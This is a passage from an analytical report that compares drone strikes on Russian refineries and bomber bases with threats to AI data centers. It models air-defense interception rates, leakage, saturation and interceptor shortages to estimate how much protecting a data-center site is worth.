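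Yandex recovered faster than Amazon, which was still working on two of its UAE zones six months after the strikes there. This is probably partly because Yandex had three undamaged data centers of its own and could use other companies' buildings in a large country. Amazon's UAE region had only three zones, and by September Amazon listed all three as affected.

### Strikes on other Russian companies

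Moving to another provider did not necessarily make customers safe. After the third strike, Yandex advised its cloud customers to arrange reserve capacity with Selectel, K2Cloud or VK Cloud. Later in October, drones attacked a data center in the Leningrad region belonging to VK, the internet company behind VK Cloud. The attack may not have affected VK's cloud customers, but it showed that Ukraine was not targeting only Yandex. Amazon customers who moved to a second zone in the UAE had faced the same problem when that zone became the next target.

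Drones also attacked a data center in Balakovo that belongs to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. ServerNews reported that all systems kept working normally. Meduza on November 10 and Kommersant on November 19 listed no further strikes on Yandex itself. Russia's digital and defense ministries had by then started working on how to protect the country's data centers.

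## What do Ukraine's strikes on Russian refineries and airbases show?

Sustained attacks on commercial data centers began only in 2026, too recently to show what happens to a site that an enemy strikes for years. Russia's oil refineries, which like data center campuses are large, expensive and impossible to move, have been under attack for longer. Ukraine began striking them in 2022, mostly with long-range drones, and was still doing so in late November 2026. Ukraine has also attacked Russian airbases, where a single surprise raid destroyed equipment that Russia cannot easily replace.

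### How many strikes, and how far from Ukraine

For the most careful count, Mikula and Sabatini (2026) read the description of every recorded strike and matched it to a refinery by hand. The two economists' paper, *The Cost of Industrial Destruction*, lists 142 attacks between June 2022 and May 2026, classed as 101 direct hits, 27 suspected hits and 14 cases of falling debris from intercepted drones. Attacks rose from one in 2022 and four in 2023 to 22 in 2024 and 83 in 2025, with 32 in the first five months of 2026. A count by the Russian outlet Vot Tak, reported in Hromadske's *Ukraine has struck Russian oil refineries 158 times* (2026), is slightly higher.

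Kramarchuk (2026), in *Since the start of the year, Ukrainian drones have struck oil refineries*, gives a much larger figure of 194 strikes on refineries in the first half of 2026 alone, citing the Financial Times and the Polish firm Rochan Consulting. The law firm Steptoe uses the same number for strikes on energy targets of every kind in *Ukraine's kinetic sanctions against Russian energy infrastructure add new pressure* (2026). Steptoe must be right, because Kramarchuk also says that successful refinery strikes reached a monthly record of 16 in May, and six months at that rate would total only 96.

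Distance protects Russian refineries less than it used to. Meduza's *Ukraine’s long-range strikes are reaching twice as deep but not surging* (2026) found that the median distance of targets deep inside Russia rose from 400 to 800 kilometers in the year to May 2026. In July, Ukrainian drones hit a refinery in Tyumen, more than 2,400 kilometers from the border, according to Associated Press' *Ukrainian drone attack on oil hub deep inside Russia kills 13* (2026). The Omsk refinery, Russia's largest, is slightly farther from the border, at 2,500 kilometers. Vot Tak had listed it as one of the last two major refineries that Ukraine had not reached. Drones struck it on July 6 and again on October 8, according to Meduza's *Black smoke rises over Russia’s largest oil refinery* (2026).

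Ukraine mostly returns to places it has struck before. Only 10–20% of the deep strikes in Meduza's analysis hit somewhere more than 10 kilometers from an earlier target. By early August 2026, Ukraine had struck the Yaroslavl refinery at least six times that year, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones launch the ‘largest attack’ on Russia’s Yaroslavl region, governor says* (2026). Vot Tak counted 15 strikes on each of the refineries at Ryazan and Saratov.

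### How much refining Russia lost

Russia classified nearly all its oil data after the full-scale invasion, so outside analysts estimate output from tanker movements, satellite images and industry sources. They estimate that refining fell during heavy attacks and recovered when the attacks eased.

The first big wave of refinery strikes began in August 2025. By mid-September it had put 1.6 million barrels a day of refining capacity out of action, according to data from the energy information service IRR cited by Meduza. Actual output fell by much less. Sergey Vakulenko of the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center later estimated the drop at no more than 480,000 barrels a day, or 9% (*Russian Oil Sector Battered but Not Broken by Ukrainian Air Attacks*, 2026). Russian refineries have more capacity than they normally use, so they could start idle units when drones hit the working ones. By late October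 2025 the amount of capacity out of action was back to normal, even though the strikes had slowed only slightly.

Late in 2025 the International Energy Agency nevertheless expected Russian refining to stay low until the middle of 2026, as Euromaidan Press' *Global energy watchdog* reported. The forecast underestimated repairs. Vakulenko's figures imply that Russia refined about 5.3 million barrels a day in July 2025, and after a quieter winter it was back to 5.2 million by the end of March 2026. But the forecast also left out future attacks, which soon reversed the recovery.

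The table shows output during 2026. The spring figures come from Vakulenko and July's from Steptoe. June's comes from *Russia* (2026) by the Warsaw think tank OSW, which uses data from the tracking firm Kpler. The table's last two figures are estimates by the consultancy Rystad Energy, reported by Bloomberg and repeated in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian oil refining drops to 20-year low* (2026). The analysts use different methods, so small differences between rows mean little.

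| Date in 2026 | Crude oil refined, million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| End of March | About 5.2 |
| April and May | Down by up to 0.7, to about 4.5 |
| June | 4.1 |
| July | About 3.6 |
| October 30 | About 5.3 |
| November 23 | 2.6–2.7 |

The jump in oil processing in October is the best evidence of how quickly refineries recover when drone strikes let up. US President Donald Trump announced an energy ceasefire on October 11. Neither side acknowledged it, but Ukrainian strikes eased for about two weeks. *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites two industry sources who put processing at over 700,000 metric tons a day at the end of October. Their figures imply that the average for September and October was well below that. So a short pause, probably combined with repairs already under way, seems to have brought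 back a large share of the lost output. Processing then fell to around 400,000 tons a day after 20 days of near-daily strikes.

Zelensky said in mid-November that 55% of Russia's refining capacity was out, according to YAC News' *Ukraine strikes 11 Russian refineries in 18 days* (2026). The Reuters sources gave a similar figure, 54%, for the combined nominal capacity of every refinery affected by the attacks, but some of those plants were still partly running. Zelensky's number was therefore closer to a count of disrupted plants than to a measure of lost fuel, though Rystad estimated a week later that output had halved since October 30. Because the decline was gradual, average output for November was only about 5–10% below September and October as of November 18.

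The Russian government, by contrast, understated the disruption. According to OSW, until June the Kremlin spoke only of "unscheduled refinery outages". By July about half of Russia's regions were rationing fuel, and officials had admitted the problem but blamed it partly on panic buying. OSW calls this the worst fuel supply disruption in the Russian Federation's history.

### Why some plants recovered faster than others

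Repair times range from days to more than half a year. The refinery at Kstovo, near Nizhny Novgorod, stopped after an attack on April 5 and was working again around mid-April. *Ukraine's refinery strikes settle into a routine of damage, repair and restart* (Aris, 2026) reports that in late July the trade publication Russian Oil & Gas Monitor expected Ryazan to be offline for perhaps two weeks. The governor of the Orenburg region said that repairs at Orsk could take up to six months because the drones had damaged foreign equipment that sanctions make hard to replace. *Ukrainian drones strike major oil refinery deep inside Russia, setting it ablaze* (Novikov, 2026) called the statement a rare public admission.

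The difference depends partly on what the drones hit. Every refinery first separates crude oil in tall distillation columns, which Vakulenko considers relatively easy to repair. The more complex units that turn the separated oil into good gasoline often need imported parts. The weapon also matters. Aris points out that Russia can often repair the damage fairly quickly because Ukraine attacks with drones, which are much less destructive than ballistic missiles.

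A plant's layout can matter as much as the weapon. Meduza's *What really happens after Ukraine strikes a Russian oil refinery?* (2026) compares satellite images of two plants from before and after strikes. The images are sharp enough to show the heat of individual units. Refinery units run around the clock, so one that suddenly cools relative to its surroundings has almost certainly stopped.

At the Kstovo refinery, a drone destroyed the main distillation unit on May 20. That unit was still cold in late July, and units that depended on it had also stopped, but the plant's other distillation units kept running. Fuel sales from the nearest loading point fell by about a third after the strike, yet Meduza concluded that the plant's overall output had not suffered much. Despite the plant's spare units, another strike on July 2 disrupted it for two weeks.

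The Moscow refinery had less redundancy. In 2020, its owner had replaced several older units with two large ones, very close together. Vakulenko says this made a lot of sense in peacetime but probably made the June 2026 attacks more damaging. He and Meduza disagree on whether drones hit both units or only one. A thermal image from July 27 shows nearly the whole plant cold, but fuel trading at the plant's rail station had resumed in late June, so the image may show only a brief stoppage for repairs.

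Ukraine's strikes in 2025 cost Russia's oil and gas sector far more in stoppages than in repairs. An executive at the Russian insurance broker Mains estimated direct damage at over 100 billion rubles ($1.29 billion) and total losses at over 1 trillion rubles, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Strikes Cost Russian Oil Sector Over $13Bln* (2026). Around nine-tenths of the loss was therefore lost profit and other indirect costs.

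Repeated strikes also make refineries harder to repair fully. Vakulenko warns that refining units weaken each time they cool down and heat up again, and that emergency repairs leave them less sound. He describes Russia's gasoline supply as a race between Ukrainian drones and Russian repair teams. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that the Ryazan refinery suspended operations after an attack in late October 2025, and that a Ukrainian official said it had stopped again after another in mid-November.

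Mikula and Sabatini used satellite measurements of night-time brightness around each refinery as a rough sign of economic activity. They compared refineries after their first hit with others that Ukraine had not yet struck or never struck. Light fell by about 30% in the area between 500 meters and one kilometer from the plant's center, and by 15–18% within five kilometers. Light in the innermost area did not recover during the first year. They ran the same test on 106 other places that Ukraine had struck, including military sites, fuel depots and factories, and found no comparable decline.

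This is consistent with the quick rebound in national output in autumn 2025, because the country could rely on spare units at other plants, while the area around a particular refinery depended on that refinery. Because Ukraine kept striking the same refineries, the study can't show how fast a plant would recover from a single hit. An AI company with one very large campus would be similarly dependent on that campus, while a cloud provider with many sites would be closer to the position of the country.

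### Why air defense did not stop the drones

Russia shoots down most of the drones. Its defense minister claimed a 97% success rate in December 2025, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian drone strikes cost Russian oil industry over $12 billion*, while Vakulenko estimates that about 10% of one common Ukrainian type, the FP-1, reach their targets. At either rate, enough drones get through to set a refinery on fire. On August 6, the governor of Yaroslavl announced that defenders had destroyed 88 drones in the largest attack yet on the region, but he did not explain the columns of smoke above the refinery.

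The attacker also chooses where to strike. The Moscow Times' *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia's Oil Refining Capacity?* (2025), adapted from an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that Ukraine can pick a less protected refinery far more easily than Russia can move its air defenses. If Russia tries to cover every refinery, each gets too little protection. Russia also has to defend other targets. Of the 1,435 Ukrainian air and drone strikes that Mikula and Sabatini mapped beyond the border regions, 297 hit refineries and other fuel sites, 183 hit other industry, 155 hit military sites and 77 hit power infrastructure. For about half, the records didn't identify the type of target.

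Concentrating air defenses helps, but it doesn't stop every drone. Moscow has some of the heaviest air defenses in Russia, but drones still reached its refinery in June. Meduza says the growing range of the strikes may mean that Russia's air defenses are wearing down, though there isn't yet enough data to tell.

Strikes also endanger people near the target. When Ukraine attacked the refining town of Nizhnekamsk on August 10, one drone hit a hostel and killed nine of the 13 people who died that day.

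### Operation Spiderweb and the strike on Engels

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases as far away as Siberia with drones that had a range of only a few kilometers. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) had brought the drones into Russia, and they took off by remote control from cargo trucks near the bases. The operation, called Spiderweb, took more than 18 months to plan, according to The Insider, an independent Russian outlet. Zelensky said it used 117 drones.

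The counts of damaged aircraft differ widely.

| Source of the count | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| SBU | 41 hit |
| NATO official | 10–13 destroyed, more damaged |
| Satellite images, early count | 15 destroyed |
| Drone footage | Up to 23 hit |
| Satellite images, another count | 11 bombers destroyed |

The first two figures appear in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025) and the next two in The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb*. The last comes from Tochnyi, a group that analyzes open-source images. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* gives the same number of bombers.

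Much of the gap comes from differing definitions. The SBU's 41 seems to include aircraft with any damage, whereas satellite images most clearly show the ones that burned. Russia also cleared away wreckage. At the Olenya base in the Arctic, burn marks pointed to five destroyed aircraft, but Russia had already removed one of the three wrecked bombers that analysts could identify, according to The War Zone's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025). The satellite counts are the safest guide to Russia's permanent losses, which were about a dozen aircraft. That is less than a third of Ukraine's figure, but still a serious loss, since Russia no longer builds either of the two bomber types that Ukraine destroyed.

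Long-range air defense was of little use because it works from the outside in. Its radars look for aircraft and missiles approaching from far away, and its batteries engage them on the way. The Spiderweb drones started inside that protected area. They were small, flew low and needed only minutes to reach aircraft standing in the open. Only guards who noticed the trucks, or jammers and short-range weapons at the bases themselves, could have stopped them. (One drone also struck an earth-covered shelter and left only superficial burn marks.)

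Russia's bombers also remained vulnerable to ordinary long-range drones. In July 2026, the Security Service of Ukraine reported in *Tankers, strategic bomber, oil depots and military facilities* (2026) that its drones had flown about 800 kilometers to the Engels airbase and destroyed a Tu-95MS bomber, severing the whole tail. This is Ukraine's own account, and Spiderweb is a reason to treat such accounts with caution, but the claim to have destroyed one aircraft is modest.

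### Is a data center like a refinery?

In some ways, the strikes on refineries make data centers look more vulnerable than they are. A refinery is full of oil and gas, so a drone with a small warhead can start a fire that does far more damage than the explosion. A data center has batteries and diesel tanks but much less fuel overall, so the same hit would usually release less energy. Drones did still start fires at Amazon's and Yandex's buildings.

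Computing is also easier to move than fuel. Russia replaced some of its lost gasoline with imports, including a record 141,000 tonnes from Belarus between June 1 and 25. But Vakulenko expected trouble getting enough to Moscow by rail after strikes damaged the refineries that supply the city by pipeline. A cloud customer with a recent backup needs only a network connection and free servers elsewhere, though a large training run is much harder to move.

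The refinery campaign also depended on a scale of attack that few AI data centers are likely to face. Ukraine is fighting a full-scale war against a neighbor, and the maker of the FP-1 drone alone builds about 100 a day. Even so, Russian refining recovered whenever the strikes slowed. Repeated strikes hurt the refineries most, but a country could hardly strike a rival's data centers every week for months without starting a war. Outside a war, a data center would probably face one raid or a few.

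However, a single raid could do more lasting damage to a data center than to a refinery. Refinery equipment is mostly steel, built to hold hot liquids under pressure, and a damaged plant can often run at reduced capacity while crews patch it. Technicians can seldom repair a circuit board that smoke or water has corroded.

The equipment in a data center is also worth far more than a refinery's. Epoch AI estimates that a 1-gigawatt AI data center contains about $26 billion of servers and network equipment. A fire that ruined 5% of it would destroy about $1.3 billion of equipment. The insurance broker estimated that drones did at least that much direct damage to Russia's entire oil and gas sector in 2025, though the comparison is rough because the estimate is a minimum and repairs may cost less in Russia. Most of the refineries' losses came from lost business, but at an AI data center the ruined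 hardware could easily cost more than the downtime.

It is harder to compare how easily refineries and data centers can replace destroyed equipment. A damaged refinery unit may need parts that one foreign company makes to order. AI chips are standard products, so a new server of the same model can directly replace a ruined one. But chips are scarce even for American companies, and if an attack destroyed several large data center campuses at once, manufacturers could not quickly replace all the chips at any price.

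AI training also has less of the redundancy that saved Kstovo. A refinery with several distillation units can lose one and keep the rest running. After a hit on part of a campus, engineers can restart a training run at a slower pace in the undamaged halls, but only if those halls still have power, cooling and a working network. Building halls that can work separately would give a campus some of Kstovo's resilience, but it would cost more than sharing equipment, the saving the Moscow refinery's owner made in 2020.

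In some respects, a frontier AI developer's data centers resemble Russia's bombers more than its refineries. Russia had a small number of bombers, concentrated at a few known bases, and could not buy more. A single raid, prepared over 18 months, did permanent damage. If Russia had known that the trucks carrying the drones were coming, it could have moved its bombers to other airfields, but the operator of an AI campus could not move its racks in time even with a day's warning.

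## How many drones and missiles would air defenses let through?

An operator that cannot move its racks has to stop incoming weapons or withstand the hits. In 2026, Ukraine and the Gulf states stopped most of the drones fired at them. The United Arab Emirates also reported stopping nearly all the ballistic missiles Iran fired at it, while Ukraine, short of interceptors, stopped few of Russia's. But even a high success rate lets some drones through when an attacker sends twenty, and a single fire can cost a data center a great deal.

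### From detection to reloading

Defenders first have to detect the weapon, and a low-flying drone stays below the radar's horizon until it is fairly close. Over flat ground, the farthest a radar can see an object, in kilometers, is about 4.12 × (√a + √b), where a and b are the heights of the antenna and the object in meters. For an antenna at 20 meters and a drone at 100, that is about 60 kilometers. A Shahed drone covers that distance in 20 minutes, while a cruise missile at 800 kilometers per hour takes less than five. Hills and buildings reduce the warning time, but defenders get more if they receive data from radars farther out.

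The defense then tracks the object to work out its speed, course and likely target, and to tell it apart from birds and airliners. Next, someone with the authority decides to fire. Against a ballistic missile, the crew has minutes, and sometimes only seconds, for all of this, according to *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (Novikov, 2026).

The crew fires at the weapon, checks whether the shot worked and, if there is time, fires again. Finally, it has to reload. A launcher for the American Patriot system holds at most 12 of the newest interceptors. Defenders generally need two for each ballistic missile, so one launcher can engage about six missiles before it is empty.

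A weapon gets through if any one of these steps fails. If each of five steps works 97% of the time, all five work together only about 86% of the time (0.97⁵). Buying a more accurate gun therefore does little to protect a site whose radar often misses drones.

### What each kind of defense can stop

The prices in this table are orders of magnitude, and they cover only what the defender uses up, not the launchers, radars and crews.

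| Means | Price per shot or burst | What it can stop | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | Drones, some cruise missiles | Reach of a few kilometers |
| Interceptor drones | $1,000–$15,000 | Small drones and slow long-range drones | Speed, bad weather |
| Jamming | Almost nothing | Drones that depend on satellite navigation or a radio link | Drones that steer by camera |
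| Lasers | A few dollars of electricity | Drones | Fog and cloud; one target at a time; few in service |
| Guided rockets and short-range missiles | $25,000–$500,000 | Drones, cruise missiles | Price and stocks |
| Medium-range missiles | $500,000 to over $1 million | Drones, cruise missiles | Of little use against ballistic missiles |
| Patriot and similar systems | About $4 million or more, usually fired in pairs | Ballistic missiles and anything slower | Very scarce |

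Air defense equipment can cost far more than its ammunition. Sweden and Denmark agreed to spend €246 million on Tridon Mk2 guns for Ukraine, enough to complete an air defense battalion (Wilk and Żochowski, 2026, *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*).

Interceptor drones have done the most to make defense cheaper. They chase an attacking drone and ram it or explode beside it. By February 2026, they accounted for about a third of the drones Ukraine stopped. Zoria (2026) writes in *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now* that they and mobile fire groups (gun crews on trucks) catch most slow drones. According to Breaking Defense (2026), RUSI found that Ukraine had also cut the cost of interception by using new fighter tactics and arming other kinds of aircraft.

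Russia responded by building faster drones. Its jet-powered Geran-4, a descendant of the Shahed, flies much higher and about three times as fast as the propeller version, so many interceptor drones cannot catch it. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026) describes Ukraine's search for interceptors that can.

Jamming has also become somewhat less effective. Russia fits long-range drones with antennas that resist it, and the Geran-4 drone can keep following its target after losing contact with its operator. However, Ukraine has used an electronic system called Lima to make Russian Kinzhal missiles miss by a wide margin.

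A data center defended only by cheap weapons, such as guns and interceptor drones, would still be vulnerable to ballistic missiles. UNITED24 Media's *Why Are Russian Ballistic Missiles So Hard for Ukraine to Stop?* explains that defenders can hit a cruise missile with many kinds of weapon once they have spotted it, but only a few systems, such as Patriot, THAAD and Israel's Arrow, can stop a ballistic missile, which is much faster.

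### What Ukraine and the Gulf states stopped

The most consistent monthly figures for Ukraine come from *Ukraine Air War Monitor*, a newsletter by the data analyst Marcus Welsch that draws on a database of Russian strikes since 2022. The rates below are from *Vol XIV* (Welsch 2026) and two later issues, *Vol XVII* and *Vol XIX*.

| Month in 2026 | Long-range drones stopped | Cruise missiles stopped | Ballistic missiles stopped |
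|---|---|---|---|
| January | 83% | 62% | 40% |
| February | 87% | 64% | 30% |
| April | 89% | 89% | 17% |
| May | 91.5% | 78% | 26% |
| July | 86.8% | 68% | 28% |

Ukraine's defense against drones improved until May, then worsened as Russia switched to jet-powered models. On three consecutive nights in September, Ukraine stopped about 86% of the drones, according to bne IntelliNews' *Missile War Monitor*. In October, it stopped 89% of conventional Shaheds but only 66% of jet-powered ones, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). Since the combined rate was 75%, about 60% of the Shaheds must have been jet-powered.

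Ukraine downed 5,284 of 6,421 drones (82%) in November, according to its air force's daily reports, which Owl Insight (2026) added up in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*. It downed about 73% of jet-powered drones and 89% of the rest. In the last full week of the month, it downed 77% of the jet-powered drones, an improvement on the monthly rate (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). About 255 jet-powered drones still got past the defenses that week, compared with roughly 70 others.

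Ukraine became much worse at intercepting ballistic missiles in the autumn. From September to late November, it shot down 26 of the 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles that a research group estimated Russia had launched, or 8%, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

The UAE said it destroyed 172 of 186 ballistic missiles in the first days of Iran's attacks, while 13 fell into the sea and one landed on its soil. It also said it downed 755 of 812 drones, or 93%, and the other 57 landed, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *UAE intercepts 186 ballistic missiles and 812 drones amid Iranian attacks*. Saudi Arabia stopped 252 of 278 Houthi attacks over five months, or 91%, according to an intelligence assessment described by Harding (2026) in *Saudi Arabia shoots down 90 per cent of Houthi missiles*.

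The gap between 8% and the UAE's near-perfect score probably has two main causes. The UAE still had interceptors to fire, while many Ukrainian launchers had none left. Russia also made its missiles harder to hit, first by adding evasive maneuvers and then by steepening their final dive. Planners therefore can't assume that a Patriot battery will keep performing at either level, since one that does very well on the first day of a war could be stopping almost nothing by the third month.

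A small number of missiles can also do most of the damage. Welsch's July figures imply that about 640 drones and 170 missiles got past Ukraine's defenses. The missiles were a fifth of these weapons but carried 72% of the explosive.

### Why the published rates mislead

Decoys distort the interception rates for drones. In February, only about 63% of Russia's long-range drones were of the Shahed type, and most of the others were decoys. If defenders stopped 95% of the decoys, the overall rate of 87% would mean they stopped only about 82% of the Shaheds. If they sensibly ignored some decoys, the published rate would instead understate their performance.

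Two official counts for October suggest how many drones are decoys. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds and 4,455 other drones, which include conventional Shaheds and decoys. The armed forces counted 4,859 Shaheds destroyed, including jet-powered ones. If both counts used the same records, 2,171 of the 4,455 other drones were conventional Shaheds, and the rest, about half, were decoys or similar cheap drones.

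Missile rates have a different weakness. Ukraine has not disclosed how many ballistic missiles Russia launched in the autumn, so the 8% depends on an outside estimate. Such records can be incomplete. Owl Insight's totals for November, for example, include more missiles shot down (at least 194) than launched (at least 159).

Governments at war also have reasons to exaggerate. Russia's defense ministry said it destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November but published nothing about those that got through, and Owl Insight considers the figure heavily manipulated. The head of the Gulf Cooperation Council said in June that its members had intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles and drones (Gulf Times, *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*, 2026). In November, the council's head told the United Nations that Iran had *fired* over 7,000 (Kossaify, *Iran fired over 7,000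 missiles and drones at Gulf nations*, 2026). Both statements may be true, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them. Aletihad's later total for the UAE lists 520 ballistic missiles and 2,221 drones as "engaged", which doesn't show how many the defenders hit.

Debris from an intercepted weapon can still do damage. On one of the September nights, 21 of 149 drones got through and struck 13 places, and debris fell on nine more. In a raid on February 12, weapons hit 13 places and debris fell on 14, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia targets Kyiv, Ukrainian cities with ballistic missiles*. Falling debris is a greater threat to outdoor cooling fans and transformers than to a computer hall with a strong roof. This risk is a reason to intercept drones well before they reach the site.

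Estimates that count every drone that gets through as a hit can be too high. In May, a quarter of the Russian drones that got through missed their targets, but in autumn 2025 only 2% did, so a defender can't count on misses.

National rates also reflect a whole country's combined defenses. A drone that flies for hours across Ukraine may pass several gun crews, jammers and interceptor teams, all of which contribute to the 86% rate. A data center near a coast or a hostile border would have fewer of these defenses in front of it. A single site can also be hit despite a high national rate. The UAE was stopping about 93% of Iran's drones when two hit Amazon's buildings.

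### Working out the leakage

Suppose an attacker sends *n* weapons and the defense stops each one with probability *p*. On average, *n* × (1 − *p*) get through. If the outcome for one weapon does not affect the others, the chance that none gets through is *pⁿ*.

With 20 drones and an interception rate of 86%, an average of 20 × 0.14 = 2.8 drones get through, and the chance that none does is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. If an inner layer of point defense independently stops 70% of the drones that pass the outer one, each drone has a 0.14 × 0.30 = 4.2% chance of getting through. The average falls to 0.84, and the chance that none gets through rises to about 42%.

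| Raid | Share stopped | Average number getting through | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 drones, outer layer only | 86% | 2.8 | 5% |
| 20 drones, with inner layer | 95.8% | 0.84 | 42% |
| 20 jet drones, outer layer only | 73% | 5.4 | 0.2% |
| 5 ballistic missiles, February rate | 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 5 ballistic missiles, autumn rate | 8% | 4.6 | Practically zero |

The inner layer is well worth having because it prevents 70% of the expected hits, but the site would still be hit at least once in more than half of such raids. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 20 drones, the two layers together would need to stop an average of 99.5% of drones. With an outer layer at 86%, the inner one would need to stop about 96% of the drones that reached it, a higher rate than Ukraine's whole national defense achieved in any of these months. An operator should plan for a few drones to reach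 the site.

### What happens when the layers fail together

The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which they may not if they rely on the same radar. Cloud providers made a similar assumption about their availability zones, and it failed for a similar reason. Suppose half of the drones that escape the outer layer do so because the shared radar never detected them. The inner layer can't shoot at those either. Of every 100 drones, 7 pass both layers undetected, and the inner layer stops 70% of the other 7 that escape the outer layer. About 9 get through instead of 4. For a raid of 20 drones, the average number that get through rises from 0.84 to 1.8, and the chance that none do drops from 42% to 15%. A separate sensor for the inner layer, such as cameras or microphones, may help more than another gun.

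Failures can also cluster in time. Fog grounds interceptor drones, and bad weather can keep fighters from hunting cruise missiles. Ukraine's success rate against drones in February varied between 72% and 94% depending on the region and the type of attack. A defense that stops 96% of drones on four nights out of five and 46% on the fifth still averages 86%. A site that faces 20 drones on one of those nights has a 35% chance of escaping untouched, up from the 5% calculated above. But on the bad nights, nearly 11 drones get through on average. A site that could repair the damage from two or three hits might not recover from 11, so the operator needs to know how bad the worst nights are as well as the average.

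Two raids in February suggest this clustering is real. On February 8, Ukraine shot down one of 11 Iskander ballistic missiles near Kyiv. Four days later, Russia launched 24 ballistic missiles and one other missile, and the air force's totals imply Ukraine stopped 13 to 16 of the 25. If Ukraine had an independent 30% chance of stopping each missile, it would stop 13 or more of 25 in fewer than one raid in fifty. The difference probably came from something that affected many missiles at once, such as the places attacked, the types of missile or the supply of interceptors.

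### Saturation

Saturation breaks the independence assumption in another way, because the defenders run out of time or loaded weapons. Suppose a gun reaches 6 kilometers and needs 10 seconds for each target. A Shahed takes two minutes to cross that distance, so the gun can engage 12. If it hits 86% of them, it lets through an average of 1.4 drones from a group of 10. If 20 arrive together, it can still engage only 12, and about 10 get through. Drones flying three times as fast would leave it time to engage only four.

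The defender can respond with more guns, longer-range weapons, or earlier warning that lets interceptor drones engage farther out. Each extra gun adds the same number of engagements, so a defender can calculate how many guns it needs for a raid of a given size, but it can't know how large the raid will be.

Russia tries to saturate Ukraine's defenses. Breaking Defense reports that Russian strikes now usually begin with waves of many hundreds of drones and decoys. During the heaviest attacks, it is not unusual for up to 50 drones to fly in over the Black Sea within 30 seconds.

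However, Welsch found little sign that launching many drones at once overwhelmed Ukraine's defenses in the first half of 2026. On each of the four February nights with around 400 drones, Ukraine stopped at least 89% of them, slightly more than the monthly average. During a large attack on June 2, it stopped 92% of the drones and 96% of the most common type of cruise missile. Ukraine had enough gun crews and interceptor drones, spread over a large country, to handle attacks of this size.

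That is more encouraging for a country than for a single data center. A raid of 400 drones on many targets might send only a few toward each one. Twenty drones aimed at one campus would be a small raid by national standards, but they could overwhelm a site defended by one or two guns. A data center inside a well-defended region is therefore much safer than an equally armed one standing alone.

### The shortage of interceptors

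An attacker can also deplete a defender's interceptors over months. Reuters' *Factbox-What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) reported in August that the Iran war had drained Patriot missile stocks in the United States and the Gulf, and that some European countries were keeping missiles they might need themselves. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), which publishes Welsch's newsletter, says such shortages likely explain why Ukraine's success rate against ballistic missiles fell to 17% in April.

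Factories can't quickly make up the shortage of interceptors. Welsch cites an estimate that Europe's NATO members could obtain at best 400–500 Patriot interceptors and 100 European Aster-30s each year. At two per target, those would stop up to 300 ballistic missiles, while Russia was on course to build about 960 ballistic and hypersonic missiles in 2026. The UAE engaged 520 of Iran's ballistic missiles, and if it fired two interceptors at each, it used more interceptors than Europe could get in a year and a half.

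In the autumn, Ukraine received far fewer interceptors than it needed. Zelensky said the country was getting 12 Patriot interceptors a month, about a quarter of the earlier number. That is enough for six ballistic missiles, and NV cites an estimate that Russia was launching about 120 a month. The Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was also delaying about 60 more interceptors, including some that European countries had already paid for.

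A data center therefore can't get protection from ballistic missiles in the next few years just by paying for it. A government that assigned a Patriot battery to a data center would have to take it from a city, an airbase or a power station, and few governments at war would do that for a commercial building. Cheap defenses against drones are easier to expand. For example, Ukraine ordered 8,000 Octopus-100 interceptor drones in a purchase reported in early June.

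### Is interception worth its price?

People often judge air defense by comparing the price of the interceptor with the price of the weapon it destroys. By that measure, firing a Patriot at a Shahed is wasteful, because the missile costs $4 million and the drone $20,000 to $50,000, a ratio of 80 to 200. Russia's Banderol, a cross between a drone and a cruise missile, costs about a tenth as much as a Patriot interceptor and carries twice the explosive of an ordinary long-range drone. Interceptor drones cost $3,000 each, so a defender could use three on every Shahed and still spend less than the attacker.

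This comparison matters in a long war, when each side tries to outlast the other's budget and factories. It is a poor guide to whether to take a particular shot, because the defender is trying to protect what the drone would hit. A $4 million missile with an 86% chance of success is worth firing if the drone would otherwise do more than about $4.7 million of damage. A 1-gigawatt AI data center loses about $23 million per day of downtime, so preventing five hours of it would justify the missile, even without counting damage to servers.

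Comparing an interceptor's price with the value it saves is also flawed, because it ignores what a scarce interceptor could have protected later. A Patriot missile fired at a drone above a data center may be needed an hour later to stop a ballistic missile headed for a hospital. Commanders are right to save Patriots for threats that nothing else can stop, even when a Patriot costs less than the damage it would prevent.

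Point defense helps mainly by reducing the number of hits, because interception cannot make such raids too expensive to attempt. Twenty drones at $35,000 each cost $700,000. With only the outer layer in the earlier example, the attacker pays about $250,000 for each drone that gets through, and adding the inner layer raises this to about $830,000. A fire that destroys 5% of the hardware in a 1-gigawatt site would cost about $1.3 billion, far more than either amount.

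Whether a site should have its own point defense depends mostly on how likely an attack is. If guns, interceptor drones, sensors and crews cost $50 million a year and would prevent 70% of the $1.3 billion in damage that a raid would otherwise do, they would save $910 million per raid. They would then pay for themselves if the site can expect a raid at least once every 18 years. Data centers in the Gulf or in Ukraine clearly meet that test in 2026. A site that could expect one raid in a century would spend $5 billion over that century to save $910 million.

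## What can concrete, nets and burial protect?

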